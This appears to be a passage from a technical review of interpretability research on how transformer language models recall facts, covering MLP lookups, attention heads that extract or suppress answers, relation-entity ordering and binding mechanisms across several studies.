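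The team also replaced the attention outputs at the name with their averages from layer 2 onwards, which did little harm. In this simplified account, attention in layers 0 and 1 combines the pieces of the name, and MLPs 2 to 6 look up the sport. With both simplifications, accuracy was 85% at layer 6 and reached 94% when the team included more MLP layers. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. The lookup worked almost as well when the model received only the athlete's name, with no question about sport. This fits the idea that the model retrieves attributes before the prompt indicates which one is needed.

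For athletes with a two-token name, the team could simplify further. The input to the five MLPs became a plain sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname, and the reduced model still got 86% right. But a sum creates a problem for any neuron that should respond only to basketball players. Suppose it adds a score for each name and fires when the total exceeds a threshold. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both play basketball, so both totals must exceed the threshold. But

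$$(s_{\text{Michael}}+s_{\text{Jordan}})+(s_{\text{Tim}}+s_{\text{Duncan}})=(s_{\text{Michael}}+s_{\text{Duncan}})+(s_{\text{Tim}}+s_{\text{Jordan}}),$$

so the neuron must also fire for "Michael Duncan" or "Tim Jordan", or both. To avoid this, the model has to recognise combinations of names.

The simplest solution would be a neuron that computes $\max(0,\, m+j-1)$, where $m$ is 1 if the first name is "Michael" and $j$ is 1 if the surname is "Jordan". The result is 1 only when both names are present. In the team's version of this hypothesis, many neurons do this in parallel, each for several athletes, and each directly adds every known fact about the person.

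The Google DeepMind team found results that contradict the hypothesis. Cutting the connections between the five MLPs clearly harmed performance, so later MLPs depend on what earlier ones have computed. The team also removed neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about Michael Jordan. The hypothesis predicts that the same neurons matter for all nine facts, but a neuron's effect on one fact was almost unrelated to its effect on another.

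The third result concerns where the model combines the names. The team measured how far a neuron's response $E$ departs from a simple sum:

$$E(\text{Michael Jordan})-E(\text{other Jordan})-E(\text{Michael other})+E(\text{neither}).$$

This measure is zero for a sum and 1 for the neuron described above. The team compared its value before and after the neuron's nonlinear function. In the neurons that fed the sport-reading head directly, that function typically accounted for only about 23% of the total, and earlier MLPs had already combined the names.

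The team's other hypothesis, "hash and lookup", allows for such an intermediate step. Early MLPs would turn each full name into a scrambled code unlike the code of any similar name, and later MLPs would map the codes to sports. "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Duncan" would get unrelated codes, which would avoid the problem with sums. As predicted, the MLP outputs had lost 60% to 70% of their additive structure. But if the early MLPs only scrambled names, the sport would not be readable from the vector until the lookup began, and the MLPs would respond the same way to real and invented athletes. Instead, the sport became readable fairly gradually, though with a clear jump between layers 4 and 5, and known names produced larger MLP outputs than unknown ones. The team concluded that the hypothesis is false in its strict form but may be partly right.

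One neuron in layer 5 did have a recognisable role. It responded more strongly to baseball players than to other athletes, and replacing its output with its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But it also responded to "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External Links". It partly amplified information that earlier layers had already supplied, so it explains only a small part of the lookup.

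Nanda and colleagues concluded that they had fallen short of their main goal. They suspect that the lookup has little structure to explain. If the model has memorised which names go with which sport, no general rule connects them, and the intermediate results need not mean anything to a person. They recommend treating the early MLPs as a table that turns several tokens into one informative vector, and studying that vector instead of the table. In a later review, Nanda called the results "fairly negative". The results don't rule out a readable structure, but the team had the same difficulty with small artificial networks whose training data they knew completely.

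### Several layers and more than one route

The Pythia result comes from one model and one kind of fact. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested 2,000 facts of many kinds in each of two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They froze the entity's vectors after a given layer, so that all higher layers received the same version, and found the earliest layer at which they could do this and still get the correct answer. On average this was layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen. Some facts needed processing up to layer 15 or even 20.

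They then tested which of the earlier layers were necessary. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they passed Merkel's vectors through only a few chosen layers and filled the gaps with activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", the skipped layers were unnecessary. They continued until they had a set from which no layer could be removed without losing the answer. Counting the initial embedding, these sets averaged 5.9 layers in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen, and the layers were often not consecutive. For more than 80% of the facts in each model, the search also found another set that produced the answer, usually with more and later layers.

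This makes it hard to say that one layer holds a given fact, or to conclude much from an ablation that has no effect. But the search could have missed some routes, and Hochman and colleagues don't know whether the model uses the alternative routes when nobody intervenes.

Their results also indicate that the information the model needs doesn't always end up in one vector. In many cases, later tokens also need information from earlier versions of the entity's vectors. In another test, they gave the higher layers the finished version of these vectors and filled all the lower layers with activations from the other prompt. Llama lost the right answer in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56.1%.

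### Can earlier words change the entity's vector?

The Pythia model could find an athlete's sport without a question in the prompt, but an athlete's sport rarely changes. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, studied facts that change, using prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". The right answer is "Real Madrid" for 2010 and "Juventus" for 2020. They took the vector at the last token of the name from a prompt with one year and put it into the same prompt with a different year. In all four models they tested, which had 7 to 8 billion parameters, this raised the score of the first year's answer and lowered the score of the second year's. The scores of answers for other years changed little.

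Niwa and colleagues tested whether the year added the same shift to every name, with a later component working out the club. The average shift, which they estimated from other people's vectors, reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect, so most of the change was specific to the person. Blocking attention from the name to the year in early and middle layers also made the right answer less likely. The final position also used the year directly, mostly from the middle layers onward.

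Enrichment can therefore depend on words that come before the entity. Niwa and colleagues tested only years, but "not" could affect enrichment in the same way in questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?".

### Do all model families do this in the same way?

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) ran causal tracing on 17 models. In most GPT and LLaMA models, restoring the early MLP outputs at the entity's last token had the largest effect, as Meng and colleagues had found. In Qwen models, restoring the early attention outputs also had a large effect, in several cases larger than that of restoring the MLP outputs. DeepSeek models resembled the Qwen or LLaMA models they were built from.

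But Choe and colleagues got a different result in a second test, where they restored the whole vector at the entity's last token but kept either the attention output or the MLP output of the most important layers at its noisy value. The table shows how much of the restored effect each change removed.

| Model | Largest effect when restored | Effect lost without attention | Effect lost without MLPs |
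|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | early MLPs | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | early MLPs | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | early attention | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | early attention | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this measure, Qwen depends on its MLPs about as much as LLaMA does. Choe and colleagues argue that the test underestimates attention, because information can get around a blocked attention layer. They set the attention or MLP outputs at the entity's last token to zero for five layers at a time, and counted how many of the model's top 50 words were related to the entity. In Qwen models, zeroing the early attention outputs sharply reduced this count, which they take as evidence that these attention layers store facts.

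Another explanation fits both results. Early attention may deliver a clean copy of the name, which the MLPs then use to look up facts. Restoring attention would help because it undoes the noise, and removing it would hurt because the MLPs would lack part of the name. Choe and colleagues repeated the causal tracing with single-token names, and early attention still had a strong effect in Qwen. This does not rule out the explanation, because attention can also copy information from the token's own position. A more direct test would restore only the attention output while keeping the later MLPs at their noisy values. If the right answer returned, attention would be supplying more than the name.

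In later work, MLPs also had the main role in Qwen. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced facts in Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and two diffusion models, which fill in masked words using the text on both sides. Early MLPs at the entity's last token were the main early site of recall in all four. Early attention made a smaller contribution in Qwen2.5-7B and in Dream, a diffusion model initialised from Qwen's weights. The early MLPs had a weaker effect in the diffusion models, even for facts that they predicted with the same confidence, so recall seems to be more spread out in those models.

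The model family does not fully predict the pattern either. Choe and colleagues saw a clear drop when they removed early attention in LLaMA-3.2-3B, and a strong early attention effect in GPT-2 Large. Meng and colleagues had seen more early attention in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2 XL, and suggested that models with fewer layers have to gather the name more quickly. But Choe and colleagues found no clear effect in GPT-2 Small, which has only 12 layers. They also could not explain the differences by MLP width, the number or type of attention heads, or vocabulary size.

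The evidence therefore supports the general claim that early layers build an informative vector at the entity's last token, but it doesn't yet support assigning fixed roles to attention and MLPs. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found that both were active at the entity's tokens in the early layers of every language model it tested. In LLaVA-type models, which connect an image encoder to an existing language model, this early activity was missing when the entity was given as a picture instead of a name. It was present for both pictures and names in Gemma-3-12B, the main model in the negation study by Yoon and colleagues.

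## How does the model pick out the attribute that the prompt asks for?

By the middle layers, the vector at "Colosseum" carries information about the building's country, city, age and uses, but the prompt calls for only one. The model has to combine the relation, "in the country of", with the entity at the final position. In experiments, information about the relation consistently takes effect there first. Researchers disagree about what happens next. The relation may steer attention heads to the one matching attribute, or the heads may add many facts about the Colosseum and many names of countries, so that "Italy" ends up with the highest total.

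### The relation arrives before the entity

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* had already suggested this order. In its attention knockouts, the effect of the words outside the entity's name peaked in earlier layers than the effect of the name. *Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) tested the order more directly by patching the residual stream at the final position in four newer models.

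Suppose the prompt is about the capital of France, and Agarwal replaces the vector at its final position with one from a prompt about the language of Japan. If the model still outputs "Paris", the patch had no effect. If it outputs "French", the patch transferred the relation, which the model then applied to France. If it outputs "Japanese", the patch transferred the finished answer. Patches typically transferred the relation in middle layers and the finished answer in late layers. At the layer where the relation effect peaked, the model applied the new relation to the original entity in 79% to 86% of cases and copied the other prompt's answer in at most 11%.

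Agarwal also swapped only the relation or only the entity. The table shows the first layer at which each swap worked in more than 40% of cases, and how the gap changes with a 50% threshold.

| Model | Layers | Relation takes effect | Entity takes effect | Gap | Gap at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 18 | 12 | 4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 | 16 | 10 |
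| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 | 10 | 6 |

The order holds at every threshold that Agarwal tried, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the threshold. In the early layers, swapping the vector at the entity's own token changed the answer in 90% to 100% of cases, while swapping the vector at the final position almost never did, so the entity's late effect does not mean that the model identifies it late. The prompts were short and simple, and many concerned plurals, verb forms or opposites instead of facts about the world.

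In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained a linear classifier on the outputs of individual attention heads at the position just before the answer, to tell which of five relations a text expressed. It was right about 90% of the time in four Llama and Qwen models, against 20% for guessing. When the classifier received only the part of those outputs that came from the last token of the first entity, its accuracy fell to about 65%, so much of the information about the relation comes from other words. Agarwal's patches show that the relation at this position affects the answer. The classifier alone can't show this, because it can pick up information that the model ignores.

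### How attention heads extract the attribute

*Dissecting Recall* looks for the point where the answer first appears at the final position. It applies the logit lens to the combined output of all attention heads in each layer of GPT-2 XL and counts an extraction when the highest-scoring token matches the model's eventual answer. At least one attention layer extracted the answer for 68.2% of the prompts, while the MLPs did so for 31.3%. Blocking attention to the entity's name lowered the attention figure to 30.2%. When the final position could read only itself and the entity's last token, the figure was still 44.4%, so these two positions supply much of the information needed for extraction.

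The heads do more than copy a word that already stands out. When extraction occurred, the logit lens ranked the answer about 1,000th on average in the entity's vector but first in the attention output. Extraction also depends on enrichment. Giving the later attention layers an early version of the entity's vector reduced the extraction rate by up to half.

An attribute that ranks low in the logit lens may still be easy to recover. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained a separate linear map for each relation to predict the answer from the vector at the entity's last token. They used facts from a Wikipedia-based benchmark that the models could recall. At the best layer, the maps predicted the right first token 53% to 55% of the time in three Llama and Qwen models. Always guessing the most common answer would have been right 14% to 18%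 of the time. An attention head's value and output matrices also form a linear map, so a head could in principle use such hidden information to directly raise the score for "Italy".

This leaves the question of how the relation determines which attribute the heads extract. One way is to change which heads read the entity. Niwa and colleagues measured this by calculating each head's share of the attention that its layer pays to the entity's last token. They compared the shares before and after a change of relation:

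$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_h |\pi_h - \pi'_h|,$$

where $\pi_h$ and $\pi'_h$ are head $h$'s share before and after. If a layer had two heads and their shares changed from 75% and 25% to 25% and 75%, $D$ would be 0.5. In all four models, changing the relation shifted the shares far more than changing the year in the prompt did. Niwa and colleagues then selected the 10% of heads whose attention to the entity was most sensitive to the relation, and removed what these heads read from its last token. On facts that had played no part in the selection, the right answers depended on these heads.

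### Adding up partial evidence

Chughtai and colleagues describe a less selective process, in which several components each add to the scores of possible answers and the right answer gets the highest total. They call a process additive if several components each raise the right answer's score, these components favour different sets of other answers, and their sum picks out the right answer more reliably than any one of them does alone.

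They illustrate this with a model that has to recognise multiples of 6. One part adds 1 if the number is divisible by 2, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. The total is 0.5 for 12, −0.5 for 4 and −1.5 for 5. Neither part alone can recognise multiples of 6, but the total is positive only for those numbers.

To find such parts in Pythia-2.8B, Chughtai and colleagues used 106 handwritten prompts covering ten relations. They applied direct logit attribution to each head and split its contribution by source token. They call a head a subject head, which this report calls an entity head, if the entity's tokens contribute more than ten times as much to the right answer as the relation's tokens, averaged over the prompts for one relation. A relation head has the opposite ratio, and mixed heads fall in between. The MLPs at the final position are the fourth source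 of evidence.

The following logits are invented to show how the four sources could combine for the Colosseum prompt.

| Source | Italy | Rome | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity heads | 3.0 | 3.5 | 0.0 |
| Relation heads | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Mixed heads | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| MLPs | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| Total | 9.5 | 5.5 | 5.0 |

In this example, the entity heads alone would give "Rome", and the relation heads alone would give "France". The sum favours "Italy" over "Rome" by 4 logits, which makes it about 55 times as probable. Without the entity heads, "Italy" would still lead "France" by 6.5 to 5.0. If the mixed heads were also removed, "France" would lead by 4.2 to 4.0. Removing one source can therefore leave the answer unchanged even though that source contributes to it.

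The real model's scores show traces of both kinds of evidence. Its three highest-scoring tokens for the Colosseum prompt were "Italy", "Albania" and "Rome". Entity heads often add attributes that the prompt does not call for. One still promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan when the prompt is about his country. Relation heads favour a whole category. In "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", the strongest one raised "territory", "countries" and "England" more than "France". The MLPs also directly raised the scores of many answers of the right type, without favouring the correct one.

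One mixed head in layer 23 shows why the split by token matters. On the Colosseum prompt, it added 0.96 to the logit of "Italy" from the building's name and another 0.30 from the words of the relation. "Italy" was also the top token in the contribution from the relation words, probably because earlier attention had already carried information about the Colosseum to them.

Across the dataset, entity heads supplied 18% of the right answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%. These shares exclude several components that lowered the logit. Chughtai and colleagues also removed each source's direct contribution to the output while keeping the other components' outputs unchanged. This increased the model's loss for every relation they report, but the increases varied so much that the overall shares are a poor guide to any one relation. Removing the relation heads raised the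 loss by 710% for countries but by only 11% for the main nutrient in a food. For sports, removing the entity heads raised the loss by 17%, while removing the MLPs raised it by 483%.

The categories are also not clear-cut. The tenfold boundary is arbitrary, and the same head can belong to different categories for different relations. In the larger Pythia-6.9B, a head that attended only to the words of the relation still promoted "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. When the researchers blocked attention from those words to the player's name, the head no longer favoured the right sport, so information about the player had evidently reached it through the relation's tokens.

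Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of entity heads whose attention clearly depended on the relation, all of them for attributes related to countries. This seems to conflict with Niwa and colleagues' finding that the relation changed the attention patterns of many heads. However, the two studies used models of different sizes and ages. They also used different measures. Chughtai and colleagues looked closely at a few heads that raise the answer directly, while Niwa and colleagues compared all heads in each layer. The two processes can also work together. The relation may weaken some irrelevant heads, and addition can then outweigh what they still contribute.

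Niwa and colleagues also found that the year in a prompt affects the answer in two ways that add together. It acts through the entity's vector and also directly at the final position, where upper MLPs turn it into a preference for one answer. Both effects contribute on most prompts.

### Circuits for particular relations

Chughtai and colleagues measured direct contributions to the output, which does not show how the components affect each other. In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (NeurIPS 2024), Yao, Zhang and colleagues searched for whole circuits in GPT-2 medium, GPT-2 large and TinyLLaMA. They set the connections between heads, MLPs, input and output to zero, one at a time. If the log-probability of the right answer fell by less than a small threshold, they permanently deleted the connection.

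In GPT-2 medium, the circuits for 14 relations each had between 92 and 573 connections, which Yao and colleagues say is less than 10% of the full graph. They tested each circuit by removing everything else and checking whether the right answer was among the ten highest-scoring tokens. On the facts used to build the circuits, success rates varied widely and averaged 73%, compared with 98% for the full model.

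| Relation | Connections | Circuit, facts used to build it | Full model, new facts | Circuit, new facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark to country | 278 | 60% | 16% | 36% |
| Country to language | 329 | 100% | 16% | 75% |
| Country to capital | 451 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Fruit to inside colour | 433 | 20% | 93% | 13% |
| Average of all 14 | – | 73% | 44% | 47% |

Random circuits of the same size scored zero on new facts, so the search found connections that matter. Yao and colleagues suggest that some circuits beat the full model because they leave out noise from other components. But the top-ten measure is lenient, because a circuit could do well on it by raising the scores of common languages without linking each country to its own language.

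Yao and colleagues traced the roles of individual heads in completing "The official language of France is". In layer 14, a relation head attends to the relation and outputs words such as "language", while a mover head moves information from "France" to the final position. Both feed MLP 17, after which "French" is the top token. Removing the mover head made "Italian", "English" and "Spanish" more likely, which is consistent with that head supplying the link to France. Removing the relation head favoured words that aren't languages, such as "a" and "that".

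The term "mover head" comes from an account in which the head copies "France" to the final position and an MLP there converts it to "French". But Yao and colleagues found that the probability of "France" at the final position stayed near zero and that the mover head's output already included "French". In this example, the head therefore seems to extract the attribute itself, as in *Dissecting Recall*, and the MLP strengthens it. Yao and colleagues note that the copying account is based on only two related tasks and suggest that it may not apply to every kind of knowledge.

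Mover heads can also extract the wrong attribute. For the prompt "The official currency of Malaysia is called", information about both "Ringgit" and "Malaysian" had built up before layer 15. A mover head then selected "Malaysian", and later layers did not correct the mistake.

### Reading a head's function from its weights

All these methods run the model on prompts, so they can miss what a head would do elsewhere. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, instead read a head's possible functions from its value and output matrices. They multiply these matrices by the table of input token vectors $E$ and the table of output token vectors $U$:

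$$M = E\,W_V W_O\,U.$$

The row of $M$ for "France" gives how much the head would raise or lower each token's score if it read the plain vector for "France". To test a head for the relation between countries and capitals, Elhelo and Geva check whether each country's capital is among the top 10 tokens in its row for most models, or the top 25 for Llama-3.1. If it is for at least 15% of the countries, they classify the head as implementing the relation.

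Elhelo and Geva tested 20 relations in six models. In Llama-3.1 8B, the scores computed from the heads' weights correlated at 0.85 with what the heads output on actual text about countries and capitals, but only at about 0.45 for works and their locations. Removing the heads with the highest scores for capitals reduced Pythia 12B's accuracy on capitals from 97% to zero. Removing the same number of random heads left it at 95%, and accuracy on other tasks hardly changed. This is strong evidence that the selected heads matter, but the procedure could remove up to 150 heads. The scores also varied gradually across heads, so the relation does not belong to one small, distinct group of heads.

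*Dissecting Recall* had used a similar method on individual facts. For 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, at least one head's weights linked the entity to the answer. The method may miss some links because it uses plain token vectors, but the heads take enriched ones as input.

The weights in $M$ show what a head would write if it read a given token, but not whether it will read that token, because Elhelo and Geva leave out the query and key matrices. A head that maps countries to capitals may have little effect on a prompt about languages if the relation directs the head's attention to tokens other than the country.

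### When adding is not enough

*Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) constructs a theoretical model of the simplest version of additive recall, using one layer with attention heads and no MLP. One head reads the relation and promotes every attribute of the right type. Another reads the entity and filters out attributes that do not belong to it. This works if only one attribute has the right type and belongs to the entity, as "Italy" does when the prompt asks for the Colosseum's country.

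Marie Curie was born in Poland and worked in France. Given the prompt "Marie Curie was born in the country of", an entity head may promote both Poland and France, and a relation head that promotes all countries does not help to choose between them. The model needs a step that responds to the combination of "Curie" and "born in".

One solution is an associative memory, a set of weights that maps one vector to another. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) analyses both attention and MLP weights as associative memories. The vectors for entities and relations can then be arbitrary labels with no information about the answer.

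*Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of such an MLP. Each pair of an entity and an attribute has a neuron that adds 1 if the entity is in the prompt and 1 if the prompt's relation connects the two, then squares the total. The construction assumes that each country is the birthplace of exactly one person. For "Curie" and "born in", the neuron for Curie and Poland meets both conditions and gives Poland 2² = 4. France scores only 2, with 1 from the neuron for Curie and France, where only the entity matches, and 1 from the neuron for France and the person born there, where only the relation matches. Without squaring, both countries would score 2, so the MLP needs this nonlinear step to identify the fact.

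This version needs three neurons for every possible entity-attribute pair because it can also recover a missing entity or relation. Huang and colleagues note that more efficient associative memories exist, but the number of parameters still grows almost in proportion to the number of entities times the number of relations.

Ravfogel and colleagues put the facts in the entity's vector instead. The vector has one block of numbers for each relation, which encodes the corresponding attribute, and the MLP only has to select the right block. In a simplified version, Curie's vector could be (1, 0, 0, 1), where the first two numbers encode Poland as her birthplace and the last two encode France as her place of work. The relation "born in" adds −10 to each of the last two numbers. The MLP then replaces negative values with zero, which leaves (1, 0, 0, 0), the code for Poland in the birthplace block.

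For $N$ entities and $R$ relations, Ravfogel and colleagues prove that vectors of length

$$d = 6R\log N + 1$$

are enough, together with an MLP whose width grows at the same rate. A version with $R$ attention heads and no MLP also works, with slightly longer vectors. Doubling the number of relations roughly doubles $d$, but going from a thousand entities to a million also only doubles it. The facts still take up space, because the table of entity vectors has a thousand times as many rows, each about twice as long. The saving is in the weights that do the selecting.

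Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 entities. With 16 relations, models that could adjust their entity vectors learned every fact with vectors of length 128. Models with fixed random entity vectors had to store the facts in their other weights and needed vectors of length 512. The researchers also replaced all the facts and wrote the new ones into the entity vectors, leaving the MLP unchanged. The MLP still retrieved many of the new answers, which it could not have done if it had memorised the old facts.

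The two kinds of storage also lead to different mistakes. When the vectors were too short to hold all the facts, 78% to 84% of the errors named an attribute of the right entity but for the wrong relation, such as Curie's place of work instead of her birthplace. At a similar level of accuracy, this kind of mistake made up 84% of errors with learned vectors and 39% with fixed ones. "Rome" as a leading candidate for the Colosseum's country looks like a similar confusion, but Ravfogel and colleagues have not tested this explanation in pretrained models.

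Real models may combine both forms of storage. When a name spans several tokens, early MLPs could act as an associative memory that adds the entity's attributes to its vector, and later heads and MLPs could then select among them. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear maps on pretrained models, and the maps worked best well above the first layer, which fits this picture. These results show that the attributes can be read from the entity's vector, but not that the model selects them with the kind of gate used in the theory.

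## Which attention heads copy an answer, and which push one down?

A model can sometimes copy an answer from the prompt instead of recalling it from training. Given "Mary is in the kitchen. John is in the garden. Mary is in the", it only has to find "kitchen" and repeat it. Some attention heads help by attending to an earlier token and raising its score at the final position. Suppression heads also attend to an earlier token, but lower its score. The two kinds can have the same attention pattern because they differ in what their value and output matrices write. Suppression heads are relevant to negation because "not" also requires the model to avoid an answer it would otherwise give.

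### Copying a name by elimination

Wang and colleagues found the best-known copying heads by studying how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Three heads in layers 9 and 10 do the most to directly raise "Mary" above "John". These name mover heads attend from the final position to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.59. To test whether they copy names in general, the researchers took the vector for a name after the first MLP and passed it through each head's value and output matrices. The same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

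The name movers would also copy "John" if they attended to it. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 make this less likely. They attend from the final position to the second "John" and write information that enters the name movers' queries, which then match "John" less well. This information identifies both the name and the position where "John" first appeared. The position information has the larger effect and comes from earlier heads that detect the repeated name.

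The circuit therefore selects "Mary" by ruling out the name that occurs twice, so mentioning "Mary" a second time might break it. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, GPT-2 small gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" in 23% of prompts, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of "John" had no such effect. The researchers concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

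### Finding the right item among many

When a prompt places twenty people in twenty rooms and asks where Mary is, the model has to track which room goes with which person rather than answer by elimination. Researchers call this binding. The usual explanation was that the model works out which pair Mary is in, say the seventh, and then fetches the room from that pair. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found in *Mixing Mechanisms* that this method works poorly in long lists and that models combine it with two others.

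Their experiment uses two prompts. The first states that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. The second states that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves. Just before the model retrieves the answer to the first prompt, the researchers replace its residual stream vector at the final position with the one from the second prompt. The new answer depends on what information that vector carries.

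| Information in the patched vector | Answer on the first prompt |
|---|---|
| Position of the pair (second) | jam |
| Name in the question (Ann) | ale |
| Pointer to the answer's token (pie) | pie |
| Nothing relevant to the lookup | tea |

With twenty groups of items, the position almost alone determined the answer when it indicated the beginning or end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers. Many of the others came from neighbouring groups, as if the model represented the position only roughly. The name and the pointer are more exact, and the model relied on them more in the middle.

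The model needs the pointer because of word order. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "Tim" can't contain anything about tea, because "tea" comes later. So to answer "Who loves tea?", the model can't search for a name whose vector contains information about tea. It first has to retrieve a pointer to "Tim" and then follow it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether the patched vector carries such a pointer or already contains the answer. They changed the second prompt so that Ann loved cod, a word absent from the first prompt. The patched model did not answer "cod", so the vector did not yet contain the answer. When they patched one layer later, the model did answer "cod".

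The researchers then built a simple formula to predict the model's preferences. The score for the item in group $i$ is

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i;\,i_P,\sigma^2) + w_{\text{name}}\,[i=i_N] + w_{\text{pointer}}\,[i=i_R],$$

where $i_P$, $i_N$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the position, name and pointer indicate. The first term is a bell curve that also gives some score to neighbouring groups, and its width $\sigma$ depends on the position. Each bracket equals 1 for the indicated group and 0 for all others. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the formula's predictions for Gemma-2-2B scored 0.95 on one task. Using an exact position alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating every group as equally likely.

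The same mixture appeared in nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. But Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched the whole residual stream, so their main results show what information guides the lookup, not which heads perform it.

### A head that lowers the score of a repeated word

Wang and colleagues also found two heads in GPT-2 small that attend to the right answer, "Mary", and lower its score. They are head 7 in layer 10 (L10H7) and head 10 in layer 11 (L11H10), counting from zero. When the researchers reversed the sign of each head's output, these two copied names 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head.

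*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains why such heads can still be useful. For example, "All's fair in love and" should end in "war", but earlier layers raise the score of "love" because words that have already occurred in a text often occur again. When the model is about to predict "love", L10H7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers the word's score. This makes "war" more likely, even if the head does nothing to promote "war" directly. In the Mary and John sentences, the head also lowers the score of "Mary", which is the correct answer there, but not by enough to change the model's answer.

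The head's weights support both parts of this account. McDougall and colleagues calculated what L10H7 would write if it attended to only one token, and repeated this for each token in the vocabulary. In 84.7% of cases, the attended token was among the ten whose scores the head lowered most. They also built a query from each token's output vector, as if the model were about to predict that token. In 95.7% of cases, the query matched that token better than any other.

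To estimate how much of the head's behaviour this explains, they reduced the head to copy suppression alone and ran it on ordinary web text. The reduced head could use only the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was most strongly predicting, and could only lower the score of the token it read. Everything else it wrote was replaced by an average. The share explained is

$$1-\frac{D_{\text{reduced}}}{D_{\text{removed}}},$$

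where $D_{\text{reduced}}$ measures how far the model's output probabilities move with the reduced head, and $D_{\text{removed}}$ how far they move when an average replaces the head's entire direct contribution. If these values were 0.023 and 0.100, the share would be 77%. The actual result was 76.9%.

This figure covers only the head's direct effect on the output. The reduced head also kept the original attention weights, so the test does not show that the account can predict how strongly L10H7 will act on a given text. McDougall and colleagues say they can't fully explain what determines that strength. They found similar heads in GPT-2 medium and weaker examples in Pythia models, but did not work out the mechanism there in as much detail.

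Researchers don't know why training produces heads that push an answer down. These heads may correct for earlier heads that copy too readily, or they may keep the model from being too confident, since confident mistakes produce a high loss in training.

### What happens when the copying heads are missing?

Copy suppression makes it harder to judge a head's importance by removing it. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" fell by only 5%. Some other heads, which they call backup heads, copied "Mary" more strongly. McDougall and colleagues found that the suppression heads also offset part of the loss, because they lowered "Mary" less when there was less of a prediction to suppress.

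As an invented example, suppose the name movers add 4 to the logit difference, the suppression heads subtract 1.5 and the backup heads add 0.5, for a total of 3. Without the name movers, the suppression heads subtract only 0.2 and the backup heads add 2.5, for a total of 2.3. The total falls by only 0.7, although the name movers contributed 4, because the other heads make up 3.3. The suppression heads account for 1.3 of that 3.3, or 39%, which is also the share McDougall and colleagues measured for L10H7 and L11H10.

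Whether a suppression head helps or hurts also depends on the task. Saraipour and Zhang (2025), in *From Indirect Object Identification to Syllogisms*, tested GPT-2 small on prompts in which statement A is true, statement B matches it, and the model has to complete "Statement B is". Performance improved when they replaced L10H7's output with its average, since the right answer repeats "true". When the prompt instead said that the two statements were opposites, the model needed L10H7. The head lowered the score for "true", and the MLP in the same layer then raised the scores for both "true" and "false". The process worked less reliably from "false" to "true", and the model often repeated "false".

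### Listing several answers without repeating one

In these examples, the model suppresses words that it could copy from the prompt. Suppression can also help it choose among facts from training. To list three Chinese cities, a model must recall several right answers and leave out the ones it has already given. Its heads could extract a different city at each step, or the model could recall all the cities every time and then lower the scores of those already listed.

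*Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (Yan and Jia, 2025) found evidence for the second method in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Yan and Jia asked each model for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor, and studied only the lists in which all three answers were correct. For example, when a model has listed Beijing and Shanghai and is about to add Guangzhou, the MLPs at the final position raise the scores of all three cities from the middle layers onwards. From about layer 28 of 32, the attention output lowers the scores of Beijing and Shanghai, and the MLPs lower them further.

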